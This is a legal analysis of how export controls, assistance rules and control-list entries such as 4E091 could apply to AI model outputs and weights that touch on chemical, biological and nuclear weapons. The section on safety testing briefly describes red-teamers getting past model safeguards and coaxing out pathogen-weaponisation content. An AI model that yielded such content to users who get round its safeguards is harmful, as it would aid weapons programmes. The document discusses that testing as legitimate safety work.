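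Enforcement would be awkward because the guides officials use to decide which nuclear facts are secret are largely classified. A developer without cleared staff can't check its model's answers against them, and may not want to ask whether a particular answer is correct. The Energy Department has occasionally applied the Act to private work. In 2001, for example, it declared some information about a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium to be Restricted Data, but that case involved a few companies and a known set of documents. For AI models, cooperation before release is probably more useful than the threat of prosecution. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear warheads, announced that they had built a filter to identify worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

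### Encryption code and gun files

Until 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it with its source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program. The department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

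In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. But the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the panel's reasoning is not binding precedent.

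Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his computer law course. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government has more room to regulate code than an ordinary article, because code also makes computers do things. The judges returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption controls were constitutional. BIS still distinguishes between the two formats, treating a printed book of encryption source code as outside the EAR but the same code on a disk as subject to them.

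The litigation over gun files settled even less. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files from which a 3D printer could make a plastic pistol. People had downloaded them about 100,000 times by the time the State Department told the company to take them down while officials considered whether the ITAR applied. The company sued in 2015. The next year the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the controls during the lawsuit because it thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss. The court expressly left the First Amendment question open.

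The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change because the State Department had neither notified Congress nor adequately explained its decision. In January 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the ITAR to the EAR. Files on a public website would then have counted as published, so BIS wrote an exception, found in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Files for producing certain guns or their frames stay controlled when someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine. States also challenged this transfer, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. That ruling did not address free speech either.

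BIS can therefore keep published material under control by amending its own regulations, unless a court rules otherwise. But the gun exception is narrow and concerns files that a machine can act on. The closest AI outputs would be a genetic sequence formatted for a DNA synthesiser or commands for a laboratory robot. An explanation in ordinary prose has a much stronger claim to protection under all of these decisions.

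All of these disputes also involved people who wanted to publish something they had written. When a model answers a private question, it is less clear whose speech the government would be restricting, although users may have a right to receive information. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A company that sued over the June 2026 order against Anthropic argued that the restricted model and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from sanctions. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that this exemption is in a different statute from the one behind the EAR.

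### Three answers to the same question

Lawyers dispute whether a hosted model's reply to a user abroad is an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that if it is, the origin of the information makes no difference. The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is for, so a missile schematic is equally sensitive whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says more cautiously that the EAR's definition of technology, "information necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, "arguably" covers individual outputs. If it does, whether the EAR restrict an answer depends on whether the answer is public.

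Suppose a user abroad asks a model how to seal a 300-litre fermenter so that it does not release aerosols, and the model restates an explanation from a textbook that anyone can buy. The answer should be outside the controls because the exclusion applies to the information in any form, even if the model has reworded the passage and only one person reads the reply. A mistake in the reply should not change the result either. The mistaken part is not in the textbook, but wrong information is unlikely to be necessary for building a fermenter. For military subjects, however, the result could depend on where the model's developer found the information, because a fact available only on a website might be published under the EAR without being in the public domain under the ITAR.

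Now suppose that no textbook has the answer, and the model combines published studies of materials, pumps and sterilisation into a seal design that nobody has described. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a novel combination of this kind may be new controlled information even if every source was public. The wording of the rules supports them. Nobody has made the design available to the public, and it may be exactly the portion of the technology that is responsible for the fermenter's place on the list. Just Security takes the same view, and adds that a reply written for one recipient is not a publication. (The two articles are not independent, since the second reports work by the Law Reform Institute, which employs two of Bloomfield's co-authors.)

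The company might argue that its service is like a public library, because anyone can ask the same question and get much the same reply. The comparison is weak when the design does not exist until someone asks for it, and weaker if the company screens users or blocks some requests.

It has a better argument based on how much an answer adds to what is already public. A reply that puts two published findings side by side adds nothing new, and one that draws an obvious conclusion from them adds very little. If any competent engineer would have drawn the same conclusion, a court could reasonably treat it as already public. Judge Warren's ruling supports the opposite view, but he applied a statute that has no exclusion for public information. The EAR and the EU list both have one, and neither has a general rule that public facts become controlled when someone collects them. The case for control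 is therefore strongest when the answer contains a specific technical result that appears in no public source and that an expert could not readily have worked out.

Even then the control may not last. Under the EAR, a user who owes nobody confidentiality can post the seal design on a public website. The design then counts as published, and the model can repeat it to anyone. If the user is a university scientist who obtained the design during research she intends to publish, it may fall within the fundamental research exclusion from the start. The same answer could therefore need a licence for one user but not for another, depending on plans unknown to the company.

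The exclusions offer the least protection to an answer that draws on unpublished data. If a manufacturer gives a model its confidential drawings and the model reproduces the seal design for a foreign customer, the model has passed on information that was already controlled. Much the same applies if a developer trains a model on a company's private experiments, because selling access to the model does not publish everything it has learned. But an answer needs a licence only if it reveals something specific, so the model could use the drawings to warn a customer that seals wear out without needing one.

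It is harder to say whether leaked documents count as public. An employee may have posted drawings online in breach of a confidentiality agreement, and the developer may then have collected them with the rest of the web. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's account of the EAR, someone bound by such an agreement cannot legally make the information public, even if many people have since read it. A developer has no practical way to trace the history of every document in its training data. A court might hesitate to punish a developer for repeating what a search engine would also find, but no published decision seems to have addressed this question.

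### Classifying an answer before it exists

A company would have to make these distinctions within seconds for an enormous number of answers. Just Security notes that an expert typically needs hours to decide whether a piece of technical information falls under the rules. The decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which companies often don't know and users can lie about.

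An early form of the problem already exists. The Law Reform Institute and an ITAR specialist asked public models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several types of military equipment. Every model produced information that probably qualified as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, and the article does not explain how they established that it was not already public. The test is therefore better evidence that models discuss controlled subjects in technical detail than that they reveal controlled information.

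If an AI model's answer counts as an export, the company operating the model is the most plausible exporter, according to Just Security. Civil liability under export controls does not depend on fault, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model into answering. Refusing every question close to a controlled subject would be safest for the company, but those subjects include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and biology, and many students and engineers would move to foreign models without the same restrictions.

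Harvard Law Review's essay raises a more basic objection, that there is only potential access to a model's answer until someone asks a question and the model replies. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. This is a strong argument against restricting a whole model on the theory that its future outputs are controlled technology. It is a much weaker argument against holding a company responsible for controlled answers that users have actually received. Rozenshtein makes the related point about the June 2026 order that whether dangerous outputs could justify a ban on all foreign access depends on how well the company's filters work.

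A narrower rule would be easier to follow. Just Security recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive technologies and not insist that filters never fail. This seems feasible for biological and chemical weapons, because the leading developers already try to block dangerous answers on those subjects. Their filters block answers based on subject and potential harm, regardless of whether the information has been published, so even a good filter will inevitably block some public information. A company can choose to block public information, but BIS's own regulations exclude it from control. To require companies to block it, BIS would have to write another exception like the one for gun files. The courts might then have to decide the free-speech question that the encryption and gun cases left open.

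According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic named two models but did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help someone develop. This made the order simple to apply, but it also blocked textbook answers as well as dangerous ones.

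## Can assistance be forbidden when the information is public?

If a man tells a microbiologist that he is building a biological weapon and she explains a textbook chapter to him, the controls on technology do not apply, because the chapter is public. She may still be breaking the law, since several rules forbid helping a weapons programme even when the help includes nothing secret. These rules could therefore cover AI answers that are exempt from the technology controls because the information is public. But most of these rules depend on what the helper knows about the recipient, which makes them hard to apply to an AI company.

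### What the treaties forbid

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce in any way any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire biological weapons. Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention is wider because it forbids a state to help "anyone" do what the treaty prohibits, which plainly includes a terrorist group. The biological convention does not mention such groups, but its parties have since agreed at review conferences that Article III covers recipients below the level of a state.

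Neither article has an exception for public information, and neither specifies what the helper must know. But the treaties bind governments, so an AI company cannot itself breach them. Each requires its parties to adopt measures that bind people and companies. Both also protect the peaceful exchange of science, so it would be hard to argue that a government breaks either treaty merely by letting a company answer questions about biology. A government that knew a company was coaching a weapons programme and did nothing would have a much weaker defence.

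### American rules on support and services

The broadest American rule is § 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An AI developer in San Francisco and a French engineer in its office are therefore both US persons.

US persons need a licence to "support" weapons work, which includes performing any service they know "may assist or benefit" it. The rule applies worldwide for chemical and biological weapons, but depends on the country for nuclear weapons and missiles. BIS reviews these licence applications as strictly as those under the catch-all rule for exports.

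The test used to be narrower. LegalFix's *Section 744.6* reproduces the earlier wording, under which a service counted only if the US person knew that it "will directly assist" the weapons work. BIS rewrote the section in January 2021. Federal Register's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) traces the new rule to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control what US persons do in connection with these weapons. The change is significant for general-purpose AI models because a lesson in basic microbiology seldom directly assists weapons work but may well benefit someone trying to make a weapon.

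The section's weapons rules do not exempt help that consists of published information. Its separate rules on American work for advanced chip factories in China and some other countries do exclude published information and fundamental research. The natural reading is that a US person needs a licence to help a known weapons programme even with material from a public library. A defendant could reply that the EAR do not restrict published information anywhere else, and that punishing someone for explaining public facts raises free-speech problems. The contrast with the chip rules makes the first argument weak, but the free-speech argument is more serious.

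The ITAR exclude public-domain information from their controls but still restrict help that relies on it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense service*, an American provides a defence service by helping a foreign person design, develop, produce or use a defence article, a category that includes certain chemical and biological agents. *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* requires State Department approval for this help even if everything the helper relies on is in the public domain.

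These provisions are consistent if disclosing information and advising someone are separate activities. An American engineer could then post a public paper online without approval, but would need approval to help a foreign laboratory apply it to a listed agent. Brown University's *Defense Services* similarly warns faculty that using even public information or the results of fundamental research to train or aid a foreign military unit can count as a defence service.

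The definition of a defence service has no knowledge requirement. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, but an American could in principle be civilly liable without realising that the help was a defence service. The rule covers only help that concerns a defence article, however, and most pathogens and almost all laboratory equipment fall under the EAR instead.

### Technical assistance in Europe and Britain

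Article 8 of the EU's dual-use regulation covers people and companies that provide technical assistance from the Union to another country, and EU residents who provide it abroad or to foreign visitors. The assistance must relate to a listed dual-use item, although member states may extend the rule to unlisted ones. As under the EU's catch-all control, providers need a licence once officials warn them, and they must report what they learn for themselves.

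Unlike the American rules, Article 8 exempts assistance that consists of passing on public-domain information or basic scientific research. A consultant in Lyon who sent a textbook explanation to a known weapons maker would probably not breach Article 8, though she might well breach French criminal law. The exemption is less helpful to her if she works through the customer's own problem with him, because she is then doing more than passing on information.

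Britain's Export Control Order 2008 also restricts technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction, but again only if the helper is aware of the weapons purpose or has received a government warning. The Terrorism Act 2000 is much stricter. Section 54 makes it a crime to provide instruction or training in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including instruction made available to the general public. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused knew what any recipient intended, though it is a defence that the instruction was wholly for a purpose other than terrorism. An AI company would presumably have a good case for that defence unless it had ignored signs of misuse.

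### American criminal law

The main American statute on biological weapons, 18 USC 175, makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization" in doing so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The statute applies to people in the United States and Americans abroad, and it does not exempt public information. Its assistance clause does not mention individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge someone who helped a lone attacker under the general law on aiding and abetting.

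A second statute, 18 USC 842(p), deals directly with teaching. Its history shows that Congress thought instruction could be worth punishing even when the material was easy to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts that someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995. The Senate voted for a ban that June, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a study. The Justice Department then concluded that such instructions were readily available online and elsewhere, that criminals had used them and would keep using them, and that existing law left gaps. Congress passed the ban in 1999.

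The statute makes it a crime for a person or company to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on the subject, intending that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person while knowing that he intends to use it for such a crime. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison, and the 2003 account puts the maximum fine for an organisation at $500,000. Someone who publishes instructions publicly can be guilty only if prosecutors prove that intent, because the provision on knowledge requires an identifiable recipient.

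The requirement of intent or knowledge also helps the statute survive a free-speech challenge. The Supreme Court's 1969 *Brandenburg* decision protects people who advocate crime unless they mean to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service notes that later cases seem to allow more room to punish someone who instructs particular people in a specific offence. The Court went further in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), upholding a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups to settle disputes peacefully. If the government can forbid that kind of teaching, it can probably forbid an expert from coaching someone she knows is using published papers to make a weapon.

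### The same answer, given four ways

Suppose someone abroad asks an American how to seal a 300-litre fermenter so that it does not release aerosols, and the reply adds nothing to the textbook explanation.

In the simplest version, a human consultant answers an anonymous customer's question about a fermenter through a website, without knowing what the fermenter is for. The information is public, so she needs no licence to send it. Because she does not know of a weapons programme, she has not "supported" one under § 744.6 or broken either criminal statute. If the customer turned out to be a foreign army's weapons laboratory, she could in theory violate the ITAR, but only if her help related to a defence article, which an ordinary fermenter is not.

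Now the customer tells the consultant that he wants the fermenter for a biological weapon. The textbook and her answer have not changed, but she now knows that her service may assist the weapons work, so answering without a licence violates § 744.6. If the customer belongs to a weapons programme run by a state or an organisation, she also risks prosecution under 18 USC 175. If he plans an attack that would be a federal crime of violence, 18 USC 842(p) may apply as well. She could argue that she thought he was joking or writing a novel, and a court would look at what else he told her and whether she asked him about it.

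In the third version, an AI service gives the answer to an anonymous user. The company is a US person performing a service, and like the consultant it does not know of any weapons aim. Unlike her, it knows that a few of its many users probably want to do harm. OpenAI had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to a letter from its chief global affairs officer to the White House science office (Lehane 2025). If one in ten million wanted a biological weapon, there would be about 80 such users, but the chance that any given user was one of them would be negligible. If general awareness of this kind were enough to require a licence, the company would need one to operate at all, and BIS is unlikely to have meant that.

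The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack had sued three social media companies for aiding and abetting the group responsible. The court held unanimously that knowing generally that the group used their services did not make the companies liable. The case concerned a different statute and civil damages, but an AI company would cite it.

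In the last and hardest version, the user tells the AI service that he is making a biological weapon, the company's filter fails to stop the answer, and no employee reads the conversation. A human consultant who gave this customer the same help would be liable. The company has the user's words on its servers, but the law normally treats a company as knowing only what the people who work for it know, and none of them knows about this user's plan. Civil liability without fault does not help the government, because the definition of support requires knowledge. Unless a court holds that a company knows whatever its software has processed, the assistance rules restrict an AI service less than a person who does the same job.

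### Could monitoring supply the knowledge?

The EAR define knowledge broadly enough to narrow this gap. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. BIS also tells exporters to look into warning signs and not to cut off information that would normally reach them. A company that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning about weapons makers would take a considerable legal risk.

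Much would depend on whether the company's systems had flagged the conversation and whether an employee had read it. A stored message that nobody has opened is weak evidence of knowledge. An automated alert is stronger evidence, particularly if the system seldom raises false alarms and the company left the alert unread for weeks. An unread alert shows little if the system's alerts are nearly always wrong. Once an employee has read the conversation and believed it, the company's position is much the same as the consultant's, and keeping the account open could count as support. A court might also combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England.

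An AI company that monitors its users may even learn more than the consultant could. She sees one question, while the company may hold months of questions from the same account, which could reveal an aim the user never stated. Just Security points out that questioning a public model leaves little evidence that others can discover independently, unlike shipments, emails and meetings. Investigators would therefore rely largely on the company's own logs to prove what it knew.

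The knowledge requirement gives companies a reason not to monitor their users. The more closely a provider watches them, the more often it will learn something that makes it liable, while a rival that doesn't monitor can more plausibly claim it didn't know. The government could reduce this problem by protecting companies that monitor their users, refuse to help once they learn that a user wants help with a weapon, and report what they find.

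BIS can get around the requirement by notifying a US person under § 744.6 that a licence is required because an activity "could involve" support for weapons work. An official may give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days. If intelligence agencies suspected a particular foreign institute, BIS could tell AI companies to stop serving it without having to prove what the companies already knew. Such a notice would work best against a customer BIS can identify, and would do little to stop someone who opened a new account under a false name and said he was making vaccines. The June 2026 order to Anthropic rested on other powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

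### The burden on safety testing

Safety testers may be the people who most often ask AI models about biological weapons on purpose. Before releasing a model, developers ask specialists to test whether it could help with each stage of a weapons programme and how easily users could get past its safeguards. Suppose an American tester persuades a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think she has not performed a service that may assist the design of a biological weapon, because a good-faith effort to prevent misuse is very different from developing a weapon. This must be right, since the rule applies only if she knows of weapons work that her service may help, and a safety test normally involves none. But when they wrote in December 2025, BIS had given no explicit assurance that such testing was allowed, and they worried that the threat of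 prison might still deter researchers.

The deemed-export rule is probably the greater burden in practice. It treats showing controlled information to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so one round of testing can require several authorisations. A Canadian who writes questions about making ricin may come under the EAR, while a British employee who receives a test protocol on turning anthrax into a weapon may come under the ITAR. Fixing the problems found in testing may involve further transfers. Licences can take longer than the few weeks developers want to spend on testing. Bloomfield and colleagues say a company must therefore delay its product, exclude foreign experts or risk a violation. They also fear that some companies will test less.

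The burden is uneven. Nationals of Australia Group countries can already receive some of the EAR information without a licence. Both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a company that plans ahead need not apply before every test. For staff who use unreleased models, Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use, which combine access limits, staff screening and logs of what people ask the model. The worst difficulties are likely to involve ITAR information, experts from countries outside the group, and specialists whom a company needs at short notice. Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe any test that a company cancelled or shortened, so the size of the effect is unknown.

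In a letter for OpenAI dated 27 October 2025 and mostly about energy and manufacturing, Lehane asked BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls to issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies did not need them. Companies could then test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licence process. The request covered exports and deemed exports but not the limits on support by US persons, so granting it might not have reassured the American tester.

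The lawyers' proposal is more detailed and has more safeguards. They want both agencies to publish guidance that guarantees response times for licence requests and states clearly that genuine safety tests do not violate the rule on support. They also propose safe harbours for approved organisations, through an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption. Possible conditions include accepting foreign experts only from low-risk countries, screening staff, keeping records for the government to inspect, and undergoing periodic audits. These conditions seem justified because a good test report may guide readers to a model's most dangerous abilities.

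Bloomfield and colleagues do not want the agencies to exempt AI companies altogether. Developers have a reason to test a public model thoroughly before release because they risk liability for its answers. A general exemption for model outputs would remove this incentive, while a safe harbour for testing would preserve it.

The regulations have not changed to accommodate the tests. The version of § 744.6 in force on 13 August 2026 has no exception for safety work, and BIS last amended the section in January 2025, nine months before OpenAI's letter. The State Department's definition of a defence service had no such exception in June 2026 either. The agencies could have met some of the requests through guidance or licences for individual companies, neither of which would alter these texts. The June 2026 order to Anthropic added a restriction while it lasted. Hoefer (2026) reported in *Did the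 US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the order's ban on foreign nationals applied even inside the United States, so on its face it included foreign safety testers.

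## Can an AI model be put on a control list?

Unlike the rules on assistance, a control list does not depend on what the supplier knows about the recipient. The exporter of a listed item may need a licence even for a customer nobody suspects. Listing an AI model would therefore avoid the question of what a company knows about its users. But a list entry needs a definition that an exporter can apply before the export and an inspector can check afterwards. Both can check whether a fermenter holds 20 litres, for example, but governments have had to find something else to measure for software.

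### How earlier entries defined software

For encryption, they chose the length of the key, the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement set the main threshold at 56 bits for systems in which both sides share a key, and their list still uses that figure. (The free-speech lawsuits over encryption code attacked the licensing system, not this way of measuring.)

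Key length is easy to apply, because the programmer knows it and an inspector can find it in the code or the manual, but it is a much poorer guide to which products are dangerous. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. Software makers moved to longer keys, and soon ordinary browsers, phones and banking systems exceeded the threshold. Governments kept the entry but exempted most mass-market products, and the United States allows many of the rest to be exported under a licence exception.

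The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software had the opposite problem. In December 2013 the members wanted to restrict companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software by its function, as software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The entry covered the systems that generate, operate or deliver such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

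Security researchers do much of this work for defensive reasons. A researcher in Boston who finds a flaw in a German company's product will often write code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. Under the 2013 wording, privately sending the company an explanation of that code could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 BIS proposed adopting the entry, and many researchers and companies objected. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. That autumn Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's version of the rule applied.

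BIS dropped its draft, and the United States asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and they narrowed the wording on software that operates hacking tools. The United States adopted the revised entry in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. An AI entry based on dangerous abilities could easily repeat the mistake unless it exempted safety testing from the start, since testers need the same access as someone who wants to misuse the model.

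In January 2020 BIS tried a much narrower definition, for software that automates the analysis of satellite imagery. The entry covered only software specially designed to train a particular type of neural network for this task, and only if it had four features, including a graphical interface in which the user picks out examples of an object, such as a vehicle. An exporter could check each feature in turn. But the entry didn't cover software that lacked even one, so a company could escape control by redesigning its product, and progress in the field could make the list obsolete.

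BIS placed this entry in a temporary series, where a listing lapses after a year unless officials renew it or move the item elsewhere. It renewed the listing in January 2021 and again in January 2022 while it sought support abroad. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do not seem to have adopted the control, so American companies faced a licence requirement that their foreign competitors did not.

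The software entry most closely related to biological weapons is 2D352 on the US list, where the D stands for software. It covers software for automated machines that synthesise or assemble DNA, if the software can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the control in November 2020. The Australia Group adopted it through its silence procedure after a meeting in May 2021, and the United States added it to its own rules that October.

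This entry is workable because it covers only software specially designed or modified for a synthesiser or assembler that is itself on the list. The list defines those machines by the length and accuracy of the DNA they make, and a company that sells control software knows which machines the software runs. For the same reason, the entry misses most biological design tools. A model that proposes a protein or a genome produces a sequence that the user could send to any machine or supplier, so the model is not specially designed for a listed one. A program that connected such a model directly to a listed synthesiser might be covered, but the model alone probably would not be.

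### The short life of entry 4E091

The United States has put AI models on its control list once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. BIS chose the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish a model's basic architecture, or rivals can work it out, but producing the weights takes a great deal of data and computing power.

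BIS justified the control partly by the risk that AI could aid weapons development. Its example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts design and produce weapons by supplying protocols and troubleshooting advice. The definition covered models trained using at least 10^26 operations (single arithmetical steps), a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and did not mention chemistry or biology. Later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular purpose, counted towards the total.

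Mondaq lists three exclusions. The entry did not cover published weights or closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. It also did not cover closed models built from published weights, as long as the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

The second exclusion allowed the threshold to rise. If a developer anywhere published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 would drop off the list, even though it was four times over the original limit. This makes sense if operations are a good measure of what a model can do, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download. But if operations are a poor measure, publishing a large model with little capability in biology could take a smaller, closed model with much more off the list.

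Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of covered models to any destination, and BIS would normally refuse. A licence exception allowed companies based in 18 favoured places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, to receive weights. The entry also applied to weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would need an American licence to transfer its own model to another company inside China. An American inspector would probably not have found out about such a transfer. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or over the internet.

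According to Mondaq, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the definition when it issued the rule, though it expected the most advanced ones to meet it soon. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, under a new administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

That announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, and that the White House announced on 13 March that the replacement had been withdrawn. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally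 in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. For a year and a half, a company exporting covered weights was relying on a press release that officials could have reversed.

The repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that dealt mainly with remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on its publication in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. The rule formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that some of the chip provisions survived but that 4E091 did not. According to Holland & Knight, the provision on weights produced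 abroad is also gone.

Entry 4E091 was therefore on the control list for 22 months, but no exporter ever had to comply with it in practice. Its removal is weak evidence against listing models in general. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and allied governments over the AI Diffusion Rule, but these probably had more to do with the rule's limits on chip exports than with 4E091, which covered no known model when it appeared. The episode does establish that BIS can write a list entry for a model and apply it worldwide under its existing powers. It doesn't establish whether the entry would have covered the right models.

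### Counting operations

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has advantages as a legal definition. A developer can estimate it before training starts and so know whether it will need a licence. It is a single number, and nobody has to ask the model about weapons to determine it. Among general-purpose models built in similar ways, more training compute has usually meant more ability across many subjects, including biology.

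Training compute is also fairly easy to check at large scale. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A project of that size leaves purchase orders, electricity bills and cloud contracts. An inspector with only the model's weights could work out how many parameters it has but not how much data its developer used, so would need the training records to check the total.

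A threshold of 10^26 operations is far too high for biological design tools. A standard estimate of the computation used to train this kind of model is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2, the genomic model from the Arc Institute in California, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

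The table compares Evo 2 with three protein models. ESM3 comes from the American company EvolutionaryScale, which published its own figure for the largest version. The Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University developed xTrimoPGLM. The figures for xTrimoPGLM and ProGen2 are estimates made the same way as the one for Evo 2. The last column assumes the chip speed given above.

| Model | Training operations | Multiple needed to reach 10^26 | Chips needed for 100 days |
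| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 | 640 |
| ESM3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 93 | 310 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 6 × 10^23 | 170 | 170 |
| ProGen2 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7,500 | 4 |

All four were far below the threshold in entry 4E091. Evo 2's developers could have used forty times as much training compute without reaching it, and models that generate small molecules usually need even less compute. The entry would therefore have missed the example BIS used to justify it, a model trained on chemical or biological data, unless that model was also enormous.

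The exclusion for models built from published weights left another gap. A company could add up to 10^25 operations of its own training to a published model, and the result would stay off the list even if all of that training was on biology. That limit is more than four times the compute used to train Evo 2.

Lowering the threshold to fix this would also cover a great many other models. A limit of 2 × 10^24 operations would just cover Evo 2, but Meta's Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, used about three times as much training compute. Every closed model of that modest size would then need a licence, including those used to handle customer complaints, while ESM3 would still not be covered. Training compute also becomes a less reliable measure over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it.

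### Looking at the training data

An entry could instead cover models according to their training data. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did something like this for a reporting requirement. It set a general threshold of 10^26 training operations, but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not control exports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

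Of the models in the table, the lower threshold would have covered Evo 2, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM but not ProGen2. It would not have covered ordinary language models of the same size. This is a much better result than a single threshold for all models would give. Developers of specialised tools can easily apply the test because they chose the data, and academic groups commonly describe their datasets when they publish.

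A still narrower entry could cover only models trained on large amounts of genome data from viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The developers of Evo 2 left these genomes out of its training data for safety. Such an entry would spare most biological research and give developers a reason to leave the data out when they don't need it. But some developers do need it, such as a team designing a vaccine that wants a model trained on the genomes of human viruses, and they would face a licence requirement.

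The word "mainly" causes more trouble. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text, so it falls outside the definition even if its training includes a great deal of biology. If biological sequences made up 3 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set, they would amount to 450 billion tokens, more than the roughly 350 billion on which ProGen2 trained, but they would not be the main part of the data. A threshold set as a fixed quantity of sequence data, rather than a share, would catch this model, and perhaps others that had picked up sequences from the web without their developers noticing.

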